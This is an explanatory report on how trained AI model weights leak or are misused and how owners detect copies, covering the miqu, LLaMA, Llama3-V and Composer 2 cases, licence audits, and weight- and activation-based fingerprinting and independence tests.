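# Leaked and misused AI models: how owners detect them and what remedies they have

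## How a deployed model leaves its owner's control

Companies that train large AI models earn money by letting others use them, and each way of doing so gives up some control. An employee may copy the model and post it online. A customer may resell it or use it for a purpose that the contract forbids. A competitor may build a product on it without permission. In this report, the owner is the developer that trained the model and claims rights in it, whether or not the law grants them. After a leak or misuse, the owner has to find the copy, show where it came from, and work out what the law and the contract allow.

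### What the file contains

An AI model has two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic there are and how each feeds the next. The weights are the numbers used in that plan. Before training, they are more or less random and the model produces gibberish. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text or images until the outputs become useful. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the largest AI developers, similarly describes a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

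The weights of even a very large model can fit on a consumer hard drive. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes. The download page also explains how to run the model with two commands, one to install a free program for serving models and one to start it.

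A copied file is therefore a working model. The US research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). A thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large to run on a laptop, but a company with a modest budget can rent the machines.

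Copying a model also leaves the original in place and working, so the owner may learn of the theft months later, or never. The model's size offers some protection, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a document. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, with the know-how behind them, which leaks through conversations, shared code and people's memories.

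### Who holds the file

How well the owner can guard the weights depends on how it deploys the model. If the owner hosts the model itself, customers send inputs over the internet and get outputs back, while the weights and any logs of the requests stay on the owner's servers. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary models outside the company only with its partner Microsoft, and gave everyone else access through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another.

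The owner may instead hand a copy to a cloud company. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers many developers' models, and Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, copies each one into accounts that AWS staff run. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer cannot enter those accounts and so cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. It keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. An owner who suspects misuse on Bedrock therefore has to ask AWS about it before any stored prompts and answers are deleted.

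Some customers want to run the model on their own machines. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* lists this "on-prem" arrangement among the five settings in which RAND found that weights need protection. The owner then controls neither the building where the weights are stored nor the hiring of the people who look after them.

Finally, the owner can publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without dealing with its maker, as Interconnected observed of Kimi K3 in *Kimi's tightrope*. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that point. The owner is left with only the licence, which permits use of the model on stated conditions.

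A private licence is a contract with one named customer, on whatever terms the two sides agree. Public licences apply to everyone who downloads the file. Some are standard open-source texts such as Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the notices. Others forbid commercial use. Several large developers write their own licences, with special conditions for big companies. People in the field usually call models released under these licences "open weight" to distinguish them from open-source models.

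### Three routes out

An insider is a person with authorised access to the weights who works for the owner, a customer or a contractor. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), also includes leaks by employees as a main scenario. Its example is a model from the French company Mistral that a customer's employee put online.

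Such a leak leaves traces on the computers that the file came from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes what to watch for around a model registry, the store from which a company's systems fetch their models. One sign is a download much larger than routine access would need. Another is an unexplained switch of a test model into live use, since an insider may find the substitute easier to take. A third is a jump in traffic to outside storage soon after someone has opened the registry. Whoever runs the registry holds these records. If the file left from a customer's server, the customer holds them and has good reason not to volunteer them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they guard unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it does not require this of businesses that only use a model.

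On the second route, a licensee, which is a party allowed to use the model on stated terms, breaks those terms. It may have too many users. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* required a company to get separate permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. A licensee may also resell access to the model without the required agreement. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to K3 as a service and takes in, with its affiliates, more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud reseller passes it. A licensee may leave out required attribution. MiniMax, another developer, requires anyone who uses its model to train and distribute a new one to begin the new model's name with "MiniMax". Finally, a licensee may use the model for a forbidden purpose.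 Meta prohibits spam, fake reviews and passing off outputs as human work, among other things.

Some of these breaches are visible to the public. Anyone who suspects which model a website uses can check whether the site displays the required name. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter. Such a listing proves resale but doesn't show whether the provider has a separate agreement, which Moonshot can check in its own contracts. User counts, revenue and purposes of use are harder to verify because the evidence is in the licensee's books and logs. Outsiders may see no trace of a model that a licensee uses only internally, though Moonshot exempts internal use of K3 from its resale and display conditions.

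Competitors take the third route, in one of two ways. A competitor that has the weights can alter them by further training, by merging them with another model's or by compressing them. The evidence that the resulting model derives from the owner's is in its weights, which the competitor holds. A competitor can also work without the weights, by sending the owner's model many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Model extraction, as the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it, is a different attack that recovers details of the architecture or the weights themselves. Distillation leaves traces in the competitor's training data and, if the original model's host keeps request logs, in those logs. It often breaches the terms of service. Databricks, which hosts Moonshot's models for its own customers, forbids those customers to train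 competing systems on the outputs and may cut off a customer on reasonable suspicion.

The routes run into each other. A leaked file can end up with a competitor, and a licensee can turn into one.

### What the owner has to establish

In a hypothetical case, a firm trains a model to answer clinical questions and licenses it to a hospital software vendor. The vendor runs the model on its own servers, and the contract allows it to use the model only in its own product. A year later, a rival releases an app for doctors. The app's answers follow the same order as those of the firm's model, and they repeat a mistake the firm's engineers know well, the misreading of one abbreviation. To obtain a remedy, the firm will generally have to show that the rival's model derives from its own, who leaked or misused its model, which right that person or company infringed, and what loss followed.

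The shared mistake could have several causes. The rival may be running the firm's weights, or it may have trained on answers it collected through the vendor's product. Both companies may have started from the same public model or trained on the same faulty textbook. If the firm also sells its model through a cloud host, the rival may be a paying customer. Databricks warns its customers that several of them may receive the same or similar output.

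The firm needs a better test than a familiar mistake to tell which of these explanations is right. At this stage it can only send the app inputs and read the outputs, which papers call black-box access. With white-box access, an examiner could open the rival's file and compare the weights directly. Papers differ on which kind of access a court would have. In *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a test for image-generating models, the judge can read the weights of both sides' models and of public reference models that represent the case of no copying. *iSeal* (2025) assumes that the judge can only query the suspect model and that the thief may alter the model's answers during the examination. The firm is in the position *iSeal* describes until a court orders the rival to hand over its weights or the rival agrees to do so.

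Either kind of examiner looks for an inherent fingerprint or a planted mark. An inherent fingerprint is a trait of the weights or behaviour that ordinary training produces and that a model's descendants tend to keep. A planted mark is a secret trait, such as a fixed reply to a strange prompt, that the owner must add before release because it cannot mark a copy that has already left its control. Researchers name these methods inconsistently; in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trigger-and-reply technique called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. If the owner planted no mark, the examiner compares the suspect model with the original, which Liu and colleagues say generally gives a probabilistic answer.

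Both kinds of test can miss a real copy or wrongly identify an independently trained model as one. Because of the risk of false accusations, *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026), which presents a query-only test, recommends using its results as supporting evidence, not definitive proof. Resemblance alone also does not show which model came first. In *iSeal*, the owner registers its model with an authority, and the test must guard against people who claim models that are not theirs.

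Even if the firm gets access to the rival's weights and the examiner finds that the rival's model descends from the firm's, the match doesn't show how the file reached the rival. The vendor, one of its employees, a contractor who maintained the servers, or someone at the firm itself may have sold it, or an outside hacker may have taken it from any of them. If the firm had planted a different mark in each customer's copy, the mark could identify the vendor's copy as the source, but not which person with access to it was responsible. The vendor's logs might identify that person, but they record accounts, and an insider can use someone else's. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives an example of theft by an insider with compromised credentials.

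If the vendor passed the file on, the firm can point to a clause in the contract the vendor signed. The rival has no contract with the firm, so the firm needs a right that binds strangers, such as copyright or the protection of trade secrets (roughly, valuable information that its holder takes care to keep secret). Comparing the two models cannot settle whether the law gives the firm such a right. If the rival distilled the model as a customer of the vendor, the rule it broke may be in the vendor's terms of service, which ordinarily only the vendor would enforce. Even a proven copy could be lawful. If the firm had published its weights under Apache 2.0, for example, the rival could build on them and sell the result, and the firm could object only to a missing notice.

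If three hospitals drop the vendor's product for the rival's app, the vendor loses its fee from each, but the copying caused that loss only if the hospitals would otherwise have stayed. One may have left over the price and another because the app works on phones. The vendor might argue instead that the rival should have paid for a licence, but it would then have to show what the licence would have cost. Either way, the evidence consists of price lists, sales records and correspondence with hospitals, and the rival holds a large part of it.

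## How known leaks and licence breaches came to light

The firm in the hypothetical case grew suspicious when it recognised a mistake in a rival's app. Real owners have usually learned of copies in simpler ways, such as when a stranger posted the file on a public website or a company forgot to hide a model's name. The public record consists of a few such cases and of audits that compared the licences of thousands of public models and programs. The cases are known mainly from news reports and posts by the people involved.

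### The miqu and LLaMA leaks

In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the language model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, people who tried the model found that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had published, in most tests. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

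Such scores could make people curious about miqu but couldn't show where it came from, since two unrelated models can do equally well on a test. Users speculated for several days. Some thought Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt, because it had recently released Mixtral as a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation by posting on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had released a copy of an old Mistral model. The copy was quantized, meaning its weights were stored with fewer digits to make the file smaller. It also carried a watermark of some kind.

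Mensch did not say what the mark was or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. The mark could have identified the customer if each customer's copy had a different one, but a company with few early customers might also have asked each of them, or the customer might have come forward. The case shows that at least one owner was marking its copies by early 2024, but it is not evidence that the marks work.

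Mensch also disclosed that Mistral had trained the model starting from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. An examiner who compared miqu only with public models would therefore have traced it to Llama 2, but would have needed a copy of Mistral's unreleased model to identify who had trained it further.

Mistral seems not to have tried to get the file removed. Mensch replied to the Hugging Face post by joking that the uploader "might consider attribution". He also said the company had made great progress since training the leaked model, so admitting the leak did it little harm. An owner whose best current model had leaked would have had more reason to fight the leak, but also more reason not to admit the model was its own.

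Meta had tried takedowns a year earlier. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed to non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan and named them in the post. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. The leaker was harder to identify than the files because Meta had sent the same files to many researchers, and it never publicly named anyone.

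Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the LLaMA weights or helped people get them, including one to GitHub over a script that downloaded the files. The files stayed in circulation through torrents, which have no central host that can remove them, and anyone who had finished downloading could supply others. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial use.

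### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Reuse without credit is harder to notice than a leak, because the user has renamed the model and often changed its weights.

In May 2024 two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it cost about $500 to train and performed nearly as well as much larger commercial models. Within days, users pointed out that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a team from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest had published earlier that month. The code and configuration files matched, apart from formatting and some renamed variables. One user raised this on Llama3-V's GitHub page and, after the post disappeared, took the complaint to the MiniCPM team's page.

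The MiniCPM team had an unusually good test for copying. It had trained its model to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts in Chinese characters more than 2,000 years old, using images it had scanned and labelled itself and had not published. Llama3-V could also read the slips and made the same errors as the team's model.

Nobody else had the MiniCPM team's training images, so the team could largely rule out a common source, such as the faulty textbook in the hypothetical case. The Llama3-V developers could conceivably have distilled MiniCPM, but they would have needed pictures of bamboo slips to use as inputs, and distillation would not have explained the matching code. In early June the two students apologised, said that the third developer had written the code, and withdrew the model. The complaint was that the developers had presented another team's work as their own,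 not that they had stolen a file, since anyone could download MiniCPM's weights.

Few owners will have anything as distinctive as the bamboo slips. The MiniCPM team had not included them as a trap, and thought of using them as a test only after a user had pointed to Llama3-V.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a popular AI coding program made by the US company Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) noted that the launch post described a "frontier-level" coding model and did not mention that Cursor had built it on another company's model.

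Less than a day later, a developer who goes by Fynn found out. According to VentureBeat, Fynn set up a debug proxy, a small program that sits between an application and the internet and lets the user read what passes through. One of Cursor's requests contained the model's full identifier, accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Fynn wrote, "At least rename the model ID." The "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and "rl" for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The digits 0317 look like a date two days before the launch.

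The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again. Fynn called the gap "probably an oversight". Fynn would have learned nothing from the request if the name had been different or the old block had still been in place.

The identifier was only a label typed by someone at the company and could have been out of date, but it was still strong evidence, since Anysphere had no obvious reason to name its own model after Moonshot's. A Moonshot employee then reported that the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, also matched. A derived model usually keeps its parent's tokenizer because the weights have learned to work with those particular tokens. Outsiders can sometimes compare tokenizers without seeing the weights, by sending chosen texts to a service and checking how many tokens it counts. But a tokenizer is also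 a small file that other developers can copy and use to train a model from scratch, so a match is consistent with descent from Kimi without proving it.

Within hours, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi. He said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" to have left Kimi out of the launch post. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and explains the choice. The company had compared candidate base models on its own code and on tests of coding knowledge. It then trained the chosen model further on a large body of text that was mostly code, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real Cursor sessions. This training heavily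 altered the model, so anyone who suspected Composer 2 from its answers alone would not have been examining Kimi K2.5 in its original form.

Whether Cursor had also breached a licence was a separate question. Moonshot had published K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. According to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026), Cursor's reported revenue was above the threshold and its interface showed only the name Composer 2. Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible violation.

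Moonshot then changed its position. On 20 March it congratulated Cursor from its official account and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot wrote that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models for customers, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because a private contract can replace the terms of a public licence. Whoever raised the first concerns at Moonshot may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks, or may have thought that it did not excuse the missing name. Moonshot said that the use was authorised, but not whether the partnership waived the duty to display the name. VentureBeat concluded that nobody had stolen anything, but that Cursor may not at first have met the attribution requirement.

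An outsider could therefore have been right about which model Cursor used, what revenue it reported and what its interface displayed, and still have been wrong to call the use unauthorised, because only someone with the contracts could check whether it was. Moonshot introduced the separate agreement for large hosting businesses only with Kimi K3, four months later. As Willison pointed out, the K2 licence had required only attribution from large companies. Moonshot should now at least have a contract to consult before it accuses a large host's customer.

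### What the licence audits counted

Unlike case reports, which begin with somebody's suspicion, an audit applies one rule to every model on a list of public models. Auditors can then calculate a percentage, but it is difficult to know what that percentage measures.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models from Hugging Face into programs on GitHub. They collected records of 1,627,519 models and kept the 9,112 with more than 20 user "likes". They then searched GitHub for Python code files that named any of these models. Since a name might appear only in a leftover comment, they analysed the structure of each file and looked for one of about 11,000 code patterns that run a model. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 repositories (project folders). They used a scanner to identify the licences in each repository and compared these with the model's licence,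 using a table of compatible licences.

Of the 362,424 links counted between models and repositories, 128,568 (35.5%) had a licence conflict. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence, usually with rules about how people may use the model, and the program had a permissive licence without those rules. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a program that kept the same kind of licence.

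The 35.5% is a share of links, not of developers who break the rules. A project that uses several models can count several times, and there are more than twice as many links as repositories. The calculation uses a few thousand popular models, not all 1.6 million.

The choice of compatibility table matters even more. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a table from the European Commission's licensing tool to the same stage, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier academic study it fell to 1.1%. They reply that the older tables miss the special conditions in AI licences, which is fair, because a table with no rule for a licence cannot detect a breach of it. But most of the result then depends on the rule that a program using a model under an AI licence must carry that licence's terms, even if the program's own code has a different licence. Without the conflicts between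 AI licences and permissive ones, the rate would be about 5%.

How serious those conflicts are depends on what the programmer distributes. Suppose a student publishes a homework project under the MIT licence, and one line of the code downloads a model whose licence forbids spam. The student has not posted the weights or sent any spam, and anyone who runs the project gets the model from its owner's page, which displays the licence. The audit would still count a conflict, because the project's licence does not repeat the ban. A lawyer might say that the student should have included the terms, or that someone who shares only the code has no such duty. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility is a matter of interpretation, and they think a more cautious lawyer would find more conflicts than they did. They also found that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts by declaring a different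 licence for the repository. This suggests that many of them picked a familiar licence without reading the model's.

The same group later checked whether the licence documents existed at all. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and a program that used the model. To keep out toy projects, they excluded models without likes (unless another model derived from them) and programs without GitHub stars. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, the model and the program all carried a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). These licences require whoever passes the work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. The researchers used a scanner to look for a nearly complete licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder.

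Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the licence text, and only 3.2%, about 130 models, had both the text and the notice. Of the programs on GitHub, 74.2% had both. But even when a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the programs that used it kept the model's notice.

Owners cause most of this themselves. A developer who uploads a model to Hugging Face can enter "apache-2.0" in a form and never add the licence file, which leaves users with no notice to preserve. Jewitt and colleagues warn that users who reuse a model without the required documents may fall outside the licence and infringe copyright, if the licence is binding and copyright covers the model at all. The owner is also badly placed to complain about a missing notice that it never supplied, and copies are harder to find because the owner can't search for the notice's text.

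Neither audit measured harm, because a scan of public code can show that a program runs a model but rarely what people do with the answers. A licence may nevertheless forbid uses such as fraud, harassment or malware. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied such licences in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. They examined the records of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had a licence with such restrictions, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. The researchers also ran a website where developers could assemble a restrictive licence from ready-made clauses, and visitors created 308 licences in fourteen months.

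These are counts of owners who forbid certain uses. McDuff and colleagues did not count breaches, and they describe the tools for doing so as "severely lacking". The existing methods for open-source software are automatic scanning, manual code review and reports from the public. Scanning can find code that uses a restricted model, but is much worse at showing whether the use is forbidden. McDuff and colleagues suggest that a public forum for complaints and technical methods of tracing a model could help, especially for universities and small companies that cannot afford to monitor their users.

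Missing documents and harmful use are therefore nearly separate problems. A gang that sends fraudulent emails with a correctly documented model would pass both of Jewitt's audits if it published its code, while the student with the homework project would fail the first one. Owners can learn something from the audits about how often credit is missing, but almost nothing about fraud.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate of theft

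All four models discussed above were open to outside inspection. Anyone could download miqu, LLaMA and Llama3-V, and anyone with a Cursor account could examine the traffic from Composer 2. The leaks of miqu and LLaMA came to light because someone posted the files. An observant user exposed Llama3-V, and the bamboo slips then strengthened the case. Composer 2 was identified by a label that Cursor had carelessly left visible. None of the four owners said that a planted mark or a routine test had alerted them. A comparison of weights did start the 2025 dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu model derived from Alibaba's Qwen, but both of those models were also public.

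A theft enters the public record only if somebody discovers it and somebody who knows about it makes it public. A company that runs a stolen model only internally, say to sort insurance claims, has no reason to post it, and no outsider would see its answers. If the owner did find out, the two sides might settle and agree to say nothing. Court files add some cases of insiders whom companies have sued or prosecutors have charged, but only after somebody has found a suspect.

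A made-up example shows how badly uneven detection can distort the picture. Suppose that in one year insiders post ten models online and two hundred companies quietly run copies they have no right to. Nine of the posted models become known, but only two of the quiet copies do. Uploads then make up nine of the eleven known cases, or 82%, but less than 5% of all cases. The public would know of the same eleven cases if there had been only nine uploads and two quiet copies, all of them detected. Studying the eleven cases more closely cannot show which situation is real, because the two differ only in how many cases went undetected.

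The known cases therefore show what can happen, what sort of clue has been enough to reveal it, and the minimum number of incidents. They cannot show whether theft is common or increasing, or whether customers' employees leak models more often than competitors copy them. A rise in reported cases may mean that there is more copying or that more people are looking for it.

A recent investigation by the US Congress gives some idea of how much use of models goes unseen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword to their joint report, they warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that tracing these derivatives is far harder than locating a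 piece of equipment. The warning supports the committees' case for limiting dependence on Chinese technology, but it also describes fairly well what happened with Composer 2. The committees noted that the public learned of Composer's origin only after an independent developer identified it.

The committees could demand information that outsiders could not. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers the first part of the report, the delivery company DoorDash told the committees its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. It had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A developer may therefore have no record that a large company depends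 on its model, and so nothing to prompt it to ask whether the company is following the licence, though nothing in DoorDash's account suggests a breach.

The committees described the three companies they examined as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The three were case studies, so even a complete account of them would not show how other companies behave. To estimate a rate, an investigator would have to choose companies at random and inspect each one's servers and contracts, including companies that nobody suspects. An owner could do something like this among its own licensees if its contracts allowed audits, but it would have no right to audit competitors or strangers with whom it has no contract.

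## Experiments that compare a suspect model with the original

In most publicly known cases, a posted file or a careless label revealed the copy. An owner who only suspects copying needs a way to compare the models themselves. Researchers have developed several methods that rely on inherent fingerprints, so they work even if the owner added no identifying mark before release. An examiner who can open both files has the most evidence to compare.

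### Why a copy keeps traits of its parent

Training starts from random numbers, so which part of the network does which job depends largely on chance. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side. Suppose that after one training run the unit at position 17 responds to dates. A second run on the same text, with different starting numbers, might put a similar unit at position 4,030 or divide the work among several units. But if someone takes a copy of the first model and trains it further, the training starts from the finished weights, so the unit at position 17 will probably still respond to dates.

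Such traits can survive a great deal of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Meta's Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still easily link the two models.

An examiner can expose a careless copy by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. To defeat this test, a more careful thief can reorder the units, for example by moving unit 17 and all its connections to position 4,030. The model still gives exactly the same answers, but almost every number is in a different place in the file. A thief can also alter one matrix (a rectangular table of weights) and change the next to reverse the effect.

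HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies certain weight matrices together within each model and compares the products. If the thief altered one matrix and reversed the change in its partner, the two changes cancel in the product. Zhu and colleagues found other alterations that HuRef misses. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes AWM, which first lines up the most informative blocks of weights in the two models, such as those that represent individual tokens, and then measures how similar they are.

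The examiner can also ignore the weights and compare what happens inside the models as they read. In *REEF* (2024), both models read the same 200 questions, and the examiner records the internal numbers that a layer produces for each. These recordings don't correspond number by number, because the two models may have different numbers of units in different orders. The examiner therefore builds a table for each model, with 200 rows and 200 columns, which gives the similarity of the model's internal responses to every pair of questions. The score, centred kernel alignment or CKA, measures how well the two tables agree:

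CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

K and L are the two tables, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. The top of the fraction is the sum of each entry of K multiplied by the matching entry of L. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the tables' overall size, so two tables with the same pattern score 1. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that the score stays the same if somebody reorders or rotates a model's internal numbers, or multiplies all of them by one factor. Multiplying them by different factors can change the score.

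Unrelated models can score higher on this measure than related ones, so a high score is not decisive. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 scored 0.99 against the chat version that Meta made from it. But ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3 8B, which come from different developers, scored 0.91 against each other, while Vicuna, another descendant of Llama 2, scored only 0.74 against the chat version. Unrelated models probably score so high because any competent model represents two passages about vaccines in similar ways, so part of the agreement comes from the input text.

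CKA may be more useful for drawing up a shortlist. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-ran REEF, which ranked the right parent first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* found REEF less consistent than HuRef as a test for copying. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, HuRef caught 89% to 92% of the suspects derived from each of six originals. REEF did as well on four of the originals but caught only 49% of the suspects derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the suspects were the original model with new standing instructions, which a comparison of weights ought to catch every time.

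The *FNF* (functional network fingerprint) method uses a technique from brain imaging that finds groups of units whose activity rises and falls together. Liu and colleagues gave each model ten passages from Wikipedia, identified 64 such groups in each model, and correlated the activity of every group in one model with that of every group in the other. They averaged each correlation over the ten passages and took the highest of the 4,096 averages as the score.

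Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.95, and a descendant with 700 billion tokens of further training still scored 0.83 against the chat version. Models with half their weights removed scored between 0.50 and 0.97 against their originals. A merged model scored between 0.84 and 0.96 against its three source models. Solar, whose developers enlarged Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48, scored 0.57 against its parent, while CKA gave only 0.32. Pairs from different model families scored between 0.17 and 0.38.

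There is a gap between the two groups, but the comparison covers few models. Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.54, about the same as Solar and Mistral. Liu and colleagues count that as a success because the two Qwen models belong to one family. But if Alibaba trained the two sizes separately on similar data, the score reflects a shared training recipe, and a rival with a similar recipe might reach it too, which could be a problem for an owner. They also treat correlations above 0.5 as strong, which is usual for a single correlation but too low a threshold for the highest of 4,096.

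### Testing whether two models are independent

A similarity score means little unless the examiner knows what a model that wasn't derived from the original would score. Zhu and colleagues use the original model to create a group for this comparison.

Take the firm from the hypothetical case, and suppose that its expert has obtained the rival's weights. The expert measures how similar they are to the firm's. She then makes 999 copies of the firm's model, shuffles the hidden units of each into a random order, and measures how similar each copy is to the rival's model. The copies all give the same answers as the firm's model and differ from it only in the arrangement of their units. If the rival trained its model from its own random start, the firm's real arrangement has no special connection with the rival's. It is one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements, so the chance that it comes out as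 the most similar is 1 in 1,000. The p-value is the number of arrangements at least as similar as the real one, counting the real one itself, divided by the total. If none of the copies comes as close:

p = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 1/1000

If four of the shuffled copies had come closer, p would be 5/1000. With only 99 copies, p could not fall below 1/100, however blatant the copying. Zhu and colleagues used 99 in one of their tests, and all the related pairs they list had a p-value of exactly 0.01.

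A p-value of 1/1000 means that an independent model would produce such a result about once in 1,000 tests, not that the rival has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being innocent. An owner who tests a thousand unrelated models should therefore expect roughly one of them to look like a copy.

The controls are valid only if training was as likely to produce the shuffled arrangements as the real one. This is usually true, because the standard methods for choosing starting weights and for training treat all the units in a layer alike. It would not be true if the developer made units learn faster or slower depending on their position. The condition applies only to the model that the expert shuffles, so the firm can check it in its own records without trusting the rival's account of its training.

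Other companies' models would not be valid controls in this sense. Suppose the expert found that the rival's model resembled the firm's more than it resembled any of 999 public models. The firm and the rival may both have trained on medical textbooks, or chosen the same design, when few of the other developers did. The firm's model would then rank as the most similar even without copying, so 1/1000 would be the wrong probability for that result.

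Shuffling and comparing a large model thousands of times is slow, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster test. For each unit in the original, they find the closest match in the suspect. Unit 17 usually matches unit 17 if the suspect is a descendant, while the matches in an independent model fall in random order. A standard formula gives the probability that an independent model would show at least as much agreement by chance. They combine the results from all layers.

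The researchers applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture, or 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. The shortcut separated the related pairs from the others without error, and its p-values for related pairs were too small for the computer to store. Comparing the models' output probabilities did not separate the pairs cleanly. For example, CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than the unrelated model Amber did. The researchers also tested miqu, the model that a customer's employee had leaked. The p-value for miqu and Llama 2 was again too small to store, which agrees with Mensch's statement that Mistral had started from Llama 2. By contrast, the p-value for Llama 2 and the later Llama 3.1 was 0.571.

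To see whether shared training data could cause a false alarm, researchers trained two models with the same design on the same data, but with different starting weights and the data in a different order. The tests found no connection between the two models. This result helps the firm because, if the rival's weights fail the test of independence, it largely rules out the faulty textbook both companies used as the explanation. The weights could still fail the test because both companies built their models from the same public model.

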